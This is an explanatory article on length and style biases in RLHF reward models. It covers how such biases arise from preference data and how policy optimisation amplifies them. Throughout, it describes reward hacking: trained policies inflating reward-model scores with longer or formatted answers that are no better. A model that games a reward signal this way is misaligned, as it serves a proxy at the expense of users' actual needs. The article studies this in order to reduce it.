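# Length and style biases in reward models, and whether non-negative or Bayesian reward models reduce them

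## What is a reward model, and when is it biased towards length or style?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful or striking the right tone. People compare answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single score, and the language model then trains to write answers that score highly. The score only approximates the quality that people want. Many reward models give higher scores for length, bulleted lists or bold type, so a language model trained on the score can raise it without writing a better answer.

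### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the later stages of language-model training into three methods. Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, trains it on comparisons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, is used where answers can be checked for correctness, as in mathematics. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A reward model therefore has to respond to style to some extent.

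*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, illustrates the whole process. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs. Finally, they optimised the policy, meaning the language model in training, to obtain high scores from the reward model.

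The human preference labels used to train reward models are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied their training data about 72 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model can therefore come close to the highest accuracy possible with such labels and still rank a large minority of pairs incorrectly.

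### The score and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard construction: remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a linear projection from the final hidden state to one number. The hidden state is the vector of numbers that the network has computed by the time it reaches the last token (word or piece of a word) of the answer. Call it z. The new layer, or linear head, is a vector of weights w of the same length, and the score is their product:

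r = w·z

Some versions add a constant, which does not affect any comparison. The backbone network can have from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

That one sum combines everything the network has encoded about the answer. If z had only two coordinates, correctness and length, with weights of 1 and 0.5, a correct answer of length 1 would score 1.5, and so would a wrong answer of length 3. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates without such clear meanings, but there too, nobody can tell from the score alone which features of the answer produced it.

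To train w and the network beneath it, developers need a link between scores and human choices. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B, given prompt x, is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. The difference is also the logarithm of the odds, so a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

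The training loss for a preference pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs, and the pairs that the current scores get wrong affect the adjustment most. The loss doesn't depend on why the person chose an answer, so it treats a pair won on accuracy the same way as a pair won on layout.

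Adding 5 to both scores gives A 7 and B 6, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward model fits the preference data equally well if a constant C(x), which can differ for every prompt x, is added to its scores. So a 7 for an answer about tax law and a 3 for an answer about gardening do not show that the first answer is better. Developers often set the constants by convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that the contractors' sample answers averaged zero. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

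Unlike adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, a bonus for length changes the predicted preference when two answers differ in length, because it changes the difference between their scores.

The scale of the scores also affects the training of the policy. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 does not change the ranking, but it raises the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88. A test that counts only how often a reward model ranks the chosen answer first does not detect this change.

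### What the policy maximises

Write π for the policy and π₀ for the model from which it started. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the answers y that the policy writes to prompts x. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as probable incurs a penalty of about 0.46 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer outscores the alternatives by more than the added penalty.

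*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The paper also proves that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change the optimal policy either. That policy is the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring answers. But multiplying every score by some number is equivalent to dividing β by that number, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

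The penalty limits how far a policy can move from its starting point to raise a mistaken score, but it doesn't correct the score. Eisenstein and colleagues make this objection, and add that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point where doing so improves the answers. The penalty applies equally to changes that improve the answers and changes that don't.

Three procedures for obtaining high scores recur in the research on reward models:

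- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, raises the probability of outputs that did better than expected and removes the incentive to move any probability by more than a set fraction, for example 20 per cent, in one update.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), draws a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each, divides by the standard deviation, and reinforces the answers that come out above zero.
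- Best-of-N involves no training of the policy at all: it draws N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

PPO needs an additional network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and cancels any constant added to every score for the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small biases when the answers are equally good. Suppose four correct answers differ only in length and score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the scores become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so a slight bonus for length becomes a training signal of ordinary size.

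Best-of-N moves the output only a limited distance from the starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the divergence between the two, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers. Even so, if the 16 answers are about equally good, a reward model that favors length will tend to pick a long one.

### Bias means a difference at equal quality

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as the tendency of reward models to give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. If two answers to the same prompt are equally good but differ in length, length bias is the difference in score that the length causes. Style bias is the same effect for presentation, such as lists, bold type, emojis or a confident tone. The same paper measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation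 marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type. Measuring bias also requires checking how the score changes with these features when the answers are equally good.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, state the distinction in the language of causal inference. For an attribute such as length, imagine each answer in two versions, Y(1) with the attribute and Y(0) without it, identical in every other respect. The effect of the attribute on the reward model is the average of

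r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))

over prompts X. A cruder method takes a pile of answers, averages the scores of the long ones, averages the scores of the short ones, and subtracts. That yields a correlation, and it can mislead in both directions.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and length doesn't affect its scores. If 80 per cent of the long answers in a test set are correct and 40 per cent of the short ones are, the long answers average 1.6 and the short ones 0.8. Comparing these averages would suggest a length bias of 0.8, although the model has none. If we swap the percentages and give the model a real bonus of 0.8 for long answers, both groups average 1.6 and the comparison shows no bias. The undetermined constants can also distort averages taken across prompts, since questions that attract long answers may have received higher constants.

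Reber and colleagues tested several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark, and estimated the causal effect of length by having a language model rewrite the answers. The crude method gave much larger effects than the causal estimate did, and they suggest that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the evaluation. This is a reason to distrust raw correlations, including many of the reported figures. However, they tested only a handful of models, so the result doesn't rule out length bias in reward models generally. They also leave open how far a reward model's measured sensitivity carries over to a policy trained on its scores.

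The thought experiment is also problematic because nobody can change only the length of an answer. The extra words may repeat a point, hedge it, or supply a missing step. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to rewrite an answer partly defines the attribute under study, and that changing the instruction would change what is measured. Because length can't be isolated, the definition above holds quality fixed rather than requiring answers that differ only in length. Every measurement of length bias therefore depends on someone's judgement of which answers are equally good.

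Style, like length, is hard to separate from content. Lambert illustrates modern formatting with two answers to a question about sleeping better: one sentence of plain advice, and a page with headings, a numbered list and bullets. The second seems to typify the style that reward models overrate, but it also gives advice that the first lacks. It recommends morning light, tells the reader what to do after lying awake, and mentions when to see a clinician. A reward model that scores it higher may be responding to this advice. Testing for a style bias would require putting the same advice into both formats.

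### Why indifference to length is not the aim

Suppose a user asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. A 15-word reply that says to assume it is a fraction and reach a contradiction names the method but proves nothing, while a 120-word reply that works through the steps is a proof. If the user instead asks whether 91 is a prime number, "No, it is 7 times 13" is a complete answer, and 150 words on the history of prime numbers would only make that answer harder to find.

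Suppose a reward model gives the full proof 3.0 and the sketch 1.5, and gives the long reply about 91 a score of 2.5 and the short one 2.0. It ranks the second pair in the wrong order. A developer might correct this by subtracting 0.02 points per word. The short reply about 91 would then score higher than the long one, but the full proof would fall to 0.6 and the sketch only to 1.2, so the reward model would prefer the sketch, which proves nothing. Its original preference for the full proof was not a bias, because the two replies differed in quality. Finding a bias in the proof case would require comparing the full proof with a padded copy that states every step twice.

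A reward model's score should rise with length as much as the true reward does, where the true reward is the quality people want. Lamparth and colleagues give a precise definition that applies to any feature. They call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known, and structurally relevant otherwise. This classification holds only for a given distribution of prompts and answers, so length could be spurious in a collection of yes-or-no questions and relevant in a collection of proofs. They acknowledge that length often works through several mechanisms at once, which makes a single label for it coarse. For example, an answer may have 50 extra words, of which the reader needs 30 and the other 20 only make it look thorough.

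A Bayesian reward model treats its score as uncertain, so training can rely less on high scores that are based on little evidence. A non-negative reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of a small number of active factors, whose strengths and weights cannot fall below zero. This is meant to keep length and style out of the sum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas.

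## How do length and style preferences get into a reward model?

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which answer a person chose, a reward model can acquire a preference for length that nobody intended. Take 100 preference pairs in which the longer answer won 65 times, and a reward model that registers one fact about each answer, whether it is the longer of the two. The model gives the longer answer a score of w and the shorter one 0, so it predicts that the longer answer wins with probability σ(w). The total loss over the 100 pairs is

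−65 log σ(w) − 35 log σ(−w)

The average loss per pair is lowest where σ(w) = 0.65, at w = ln(65/35) = 0.62. The loss there is 0.647, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives each response a probability of 0.5.

The 65 wins could have several explanations. The annotators may like long answers for their own sake, the longer answers may have been more informative, or the annotators may have had no settled opinion about many of the pairs and picked whichever answer looked more thorough. The weight is 0.62 in every case because the loss depends only on the counts. A real reward model responds to many features besides length and could in principle separate these cases, but in practice the labels are noisy and training picks up some features much sooner than others.

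### Annotators who like longer and formatted answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 of these votes and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. When GPT-4 judged answers to the AlpacaEval benchmark, the gap was wider, with averages of 325 and 239 words. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. A developer who replaces human labels with a model's labels can therefore train a reward model on style preferences that people do not have.

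The imbalance is sometimes much smaller. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

Long answers also tend to have more headings and lists, so average lengths can't show whether people were voting for length or formatting. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, separated the two across seven preference datasets. They turned each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, in this case about 4 out of 32 for each pair. A language model then described each feature in words. The researchers used logistic regression to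 estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

In the Chatbot Arena data, responses with headings, lists and bold type were 19 percentage points more likely to win at equal length. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 points less likely to win. Responses of equal length can still differ in quality, and those with lists may also be better organised. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features only correlate with people's choices, but add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice.

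Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how closely votes follow a trait on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is the agreement beyond chance between the votes and the trait, multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. In general arena data, structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. Correctness may score lower because fewer pairs differ in it, since two accurate answers can still look quite different, so the order does not prove that voters care more about layout than about truth. But a reward model trained on the votes is subject to the same imbalance, because a feature that rarely differs between two answers rarely affects the loss.

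The same researchers analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same pairs. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Experts favoured long answers only a little less than non-experts did, so the preference can't come mainly from people who could not judge the content and fell back on length. Most of the association must come from something both groups share, either a taste for long answers or the fact that the longer answers in this dataset were often better.

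Annotators also disagree about style, and a single score cannot represent the disagreement. Movva and colleagues found that the choice between paragraphs and lists divided the Community Alignment annotators more than any other feature, and they estimate that 18 per cent of them prefer paragraphs. A reward model trained on the pooled votes will favour lists for everyone. Datasets can conflict too, since Chatbot Arena voters like an informal tone and the annotators of PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious topics, dislike it. Developers often mix datasets, so the proportions can determine whether a style raises or lowers the score.

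How developers generate the pairs also matters, because votes provide no information about features both answers share. The PRISM researchers sampled from 21 language models, so the answers in their pairs differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers expressing different values. Those answers differ more in content and less in style.

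### Length that accompanies information

Judges prefer long answers partly because of what they contain. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. They hypothesize that the quality a judge perceives rises with the sum of the two parts.

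To test this, they had GPT-4 compare altered answers with its own ordinary answers to 805 instructions, with a 50 per cent win rate indicating no preference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50 per cent. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost more often than they won. Asking for comprehensive coverage raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. Whether GPT-4 favoured a longer answer evidently depended on what the added text contained.

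The division is hard to refute, however, because a longer answer's win can be attributed to its information and its loss to its desirability. When comparing detailed with concise answers, the researchers gave no instructions about desirability, which is a weaker control than holding it fixed. These tests also used a language model, GPT-4, as the judge, and its choices do not always match people's. For one instruction that asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a verbose answer, while people chose a concise one.

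Even if every annotator judges on quality alone, a reward model trained on their choices can end up with a length bias. Return to the 100 pairs, and suppose that the annotators always chose the better answer, which happened to be the longer one 65 times. Let the reward model register length and also form its own estimate of which answer is better. That estimate is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer is longer. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction of the log-odds is a sum of two terms:

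- 0.62 in favour of the longer answer
- ln(70/30) = 0.85 in favour of the answer that the model estimates to be better

When length and the estimate favour different answers, the answer with the better estimate scores only 0.23 higher. Raising the estimate's accuracy to 95 per cent increases its weight to 2.94 but leaves the weight on length at 0.62, and length becomes redundant only when the estimate is never wrong.

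The weight on length is correct as a prediction about these pairs, but it is still a length bias because padding an answer raises its score by up to 0.62 without improving it. Collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove the bias, since a million pairs with the same proportions would give the same two weights. Lamparth and colleagues point out more generally that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many comparisons there are, so the data may not distinguish a spurious feature from one that matters. They add that spurious features are often partly informative about quality.

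### Noisy labels

Random labelling errors weaken every cue, and they weaken the accurate ones most. Suppose one feature identifies the chosen answer in all 100 pairs, while length identifies it in 65. If coin tosses replace 40 per cent of the labels, the perfect feature will match 80 labels on average and length will match 59. A model that used only the perfect feature would then give it a weight of ln(80/20) = 1.39, whereas without the errors the weight would grow without limit. A model that used only length would give it a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.62. Length also has an advantage over most signs of quality because it differs in nearly every pair and is easy to detect, whereas a faulty step in an argument occurs in few answers and looks different each time.

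The errors may also be biased toward longer answers. Suppose that length and quality are unrelated, and that annotators judge 40 of the 100 pairs on their merits, choosing the longer answer in 20. In the other 60, they have no real opinion and pick the longer answer 45 times because it looks more thorough. The longer answer again wins 65 times and the weight is again 0.62, although nobody has a considered preference for length.

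Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often respond without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators were systematically inconsistent, leaning in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This evidence concerns judgements of harm. It makes the mechanism plausible for length but does not show how many long answers win this way.

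### The cue that a network learns first

The early evidence on how length enters during training comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets, starting from the language model Llama-7B:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, where the number of upvotes decides which answer counts as chosen.
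- RLCD has 40,000 pairs that no person judged. A language model wrote both answers under different instructions, for example an instruction to be unhelpful, and the instruction decides which answer counts as rejected.

The longer answer was chosen in 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD. A reward model that used only which answer was longer would learn weights of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 respectively. The imbalance is largest in RLCD, where annotators' preferences could not have caused it.

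The researchers then generated eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score within each set of eight. This removes the effect of any constant that a reward model may add to all the scores for a prompt. The average correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the highest correlation even though the longer answer is the preferred one in only slightly more than half of its comparisons.

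Singhal and colleagues also looked for the training pairs responsible for the length bias. For each pair, they took the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score and averaged it over every pass through the data after the first. This margin stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward model barely learned to tell the two answers apart. In the few pairs with large margins, the longer answer usually got the higher score when the reward model agreed with people's choice, and did so in the overwhelming majority of cases when it disagreed. The reward model seems to have learned to favor length from a small set of easy pairs, then applied that rule to pairs where it fails.

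They tried three changes to the training data. Balancing removes pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. Truncation drops the easy pairs by keeping only those with low margins, about half the data. Random pairing adds new pairs in which a rejected answer to one prompt counts as better than a chosen answer to a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at predicting the chosen answer, followed by the correlation of its scores with length.

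| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-margin pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy fell nearly to chance. Lost data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 55.7 per cent of the winners are longer, so balancing need not remove much more than a ninth of the pairs. The original reward model had apparently learned little from WebGPT apart from length. On Stack, accuracy after balancing stayed well above chance with almost no correlation, so a reward model can learn other features when they are available in the data. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation. A reward model can therefore have a length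 bias even when longer and shorter answers win equally often, perhaps because other features of the chosen answers correlate with length.

Random pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. In the added pairs, the answer labelled as better is always the one relevant to the prompt, and length does little to identify it. This gives the model a second easy cue that competes with length. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 still remained.

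These reward models are small and old by current standards. Singhal and colleagues also measured correlations, which Reber and colleagues later showed can exaggerate the effect of length. The analysis of individual training pairs is more informative because it links the reward model's confident mistakes to a specific cue.

### How few pairs it takes

If a small group of pairs can teach a reward model a rule about length, a small group should also be able to teach it one about formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested this with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had graded. They kept pairs with a clear difference in grade and deleted every example that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except for the format, and labelled the formatted answer as chosen. After training, they tested each reward model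 on 200 pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so a share of 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14 per cent is at most about 100. So few pairs are enough to create a preference for formatting because the answers in each added pair differ only in format. In an ordinary pair the answers differ in many ways, and the loss spreads its adjustment to the network over all of them. In an added pair the whole adjustment falls on the format. The formatted answer also wins every time. With 500 wins and no losses, the formula from the first example gives no finite weight, and the weight keeps growing for as long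 as training continues. The rest of the dataset did not counteract this growth, because the researchers had deleted the examples in which a formatted answer could have lost.

Naturally occurring data are less extreme because some formatted answers lose and few pairs differ only in format. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model can be, but not how much bias a typical dataset produces. The percentages also show only how often one format scores higher, so a reward model that prefers bold type in 88 per cent of pairs may do so by a wide margin or a tiny one.

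The reward model trained without any bold examples still preferred bold type in 57.5 per cent of the 200 test pairs. This is only about two standard errors above 50 per cent, so it is weak evidence of a preference. If the preference is real, it probably came from the instruction-tuned language model from which the reward model started.

### Where reward models depart from people

A reward model that favors lists exactly as much as its users do is reproducing their taste, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how far reward models exceed human preference. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Following the method of Reber and colleagues, they had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to weaken that feature,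 so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. All four models were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent. For jargon the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent, so the reward models showed almost no preference about jargon, while people disliked it. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. But they chose the more structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, about as often as people did, and they chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did.

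The result for length fits Hu and colleagues' account. The rewriting instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. People usually rejected length that came without new information, but the reward models did not make the same distinction.

The human figures for length are a weak basis for comparison, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Length had the lowest rate of the five features, at 71.9 per cent. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75 per cent, and somewhat less if they could also declare a tie, as these annotators could. Agreement about vagueness was much higher, at 85.7 per cent, but the researchers did that annotation themselves.

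To find where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, which on its own would produce a weight of 0.64. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models showed almost no preference about jargon, which is roughly what such an even split would produce. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between the five features and the reward models' choices was +0.36, against −0.12 for people's choices. The researchers conclude that reward models may turn slight regularities in the data into much stronger preferences.

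Their evidence for this is weaker for length than for structure or jargon. The correlation between length and human choice was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. An excess of longer chosen responses in the training data therefore does not seem to explain why these reward models preferred longer rewrites. The models may have learned to reward features that accompany length, as the RLCD result suggests, or inherited the preference from the language models they were built on. The bias also does not always favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several recent reward models penalise verbosity.

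## What does a policy do when it is trained on a biased reward?

Training against a reward model can turn a slight bias towards length into a near-certainty that the policy will write long answers. For any reward model and any value of β there is one best policy, and it has an exact formula. The probability that it gives answer y to prompt x is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This raises the probability of answers with higher scores and lowers that of the rest.

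*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns this into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

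Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the score as evidence. This differs from using a Bayesian reward model because the formula gives the score full weight, however little data supports it.

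### From a small bias to a strong habit

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two equally good answers, one of them 200 tokens longer. The reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens, so the longer answer scores 0.2 higher. With β at 0.05, the odds in favour of the longer answer rise from even to exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the best policy writes it 98 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.2 difference in score predicts that people will choose the longer answer only 55 per cent of the time.

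The policy can also become more likely to produce a worse answer than a better one. If the shorter answer scores 0.1 points higher for quality, the longer one's total reward is still 0.1 points higher, and the policy is about 7 times as likely to produce it.

A larger β weakens both this effect and the policy's preference for better answers. At β = 0.2, the lead of 0.2 gives odds of only 2.7 to 1.

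### Why optimisation leaves the training pairs behind

Suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt are all equally good and their lengths follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 600 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. With the same bias and β = 0.05, the best policy's lengths also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, but the mean is 800 tokens. Only about 2 per cent of the starting model's answers were at least that long. If the original standard deviation is 200, the mean rises to 1,400 tokens, a length the starting model would reach about once in 30,000 answers.

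Preference pairs usually contain few answers of unusual length, so the reward model has little evidence about how to score them and has to extrapolate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better everywhere and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

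Even without extrapolation, a small bias can come to account for most of the gain in reward, because answers differ less in quality as the policy improves. Gao and colleagues analyse a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the fraction of any increase in score that reflects real improvement equals quality's share of the score's variance. Suppose the standard deviation across answers is 0.2 points for quality and 0.1 for the length bonus. The variances are then 0.04 and 0.01, so four fifths of the gain is real. Once the policy answers nearly every prompt well, the standard deviation of quality might fall to 0.05, and its variance to 0.0025. Only a fifth of any further gain would then be real, even though the bias is no larger.

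Whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends partly on how extreme the errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. With such errors, a policy can raise its average score almost without limit while remaining very close to the starting model. For example, suppose that one answer in 10,000 has a mistaken bonus of 1,000 points. If the policy produces that kind of answer 1 per cent of the time, its average score rises by about 10 points with a KL divergence of less than 0.05, even if the other 99 per cent of its answers don't improve at all.

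A bonus of 0.1 points per 100 tokens can't produce such extremes, since a response would need a million tokens to gain 1,000 points. Length bias therefore resembles the light-tailed case, for which Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result: as the penalty becomes weaker, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit. But their proof assumes that the error is independent of quality, and length is often correlated with quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. The proof also assumes that quality has no upper bound, which is false for questions with simple answers, such as whether 91 is prime. They also sampled scores from two reward models and found mostly light tails, so the more catastrophic heavy-tailed case was probably not a danger for those models.

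### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues trained policies with PPO against the Llama-7B reward models described above and measured how much of the increase in score came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bin before and after training. The average improvement across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, is the part of the gain that longer answers can't explain.

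They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. The reward was 1 at a target length and fell steadily as answers got shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a simpler comparison, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
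| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a tripled KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the starting model, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The figure of 2 per cent for WebGPT is uncertain, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few of them fell in the same length bin as answers from the starting model. The lengths overlapped more in the runs with a higher KL penalty, where 15 per cent of the gain came from something other than length, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack is the exception, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

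The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The win rates come from language models imitating human annotators, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent. Training for length evidently changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty penalised repetition, so the policy added description instead. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate on RLCD fell from 64 to 51 per cent. The learned reward's 58 per cent win rate on WebGPT is therefore poor evidence that the policy learned much from it besides length.

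Tripling the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 was not a reliable remedy. At the optimum, it would reduce the odds in favour of an answer with a reward lead of 0.2 from about 148 to 1 to about 5 to 1. In the experiments, it reduced the average answer length from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT, but only from 257 to 250 on Stack. On RLCD, answers became slightly longer. The resulting policies won only 43 to 45 per cent of comparisons with the standard PPO policies.

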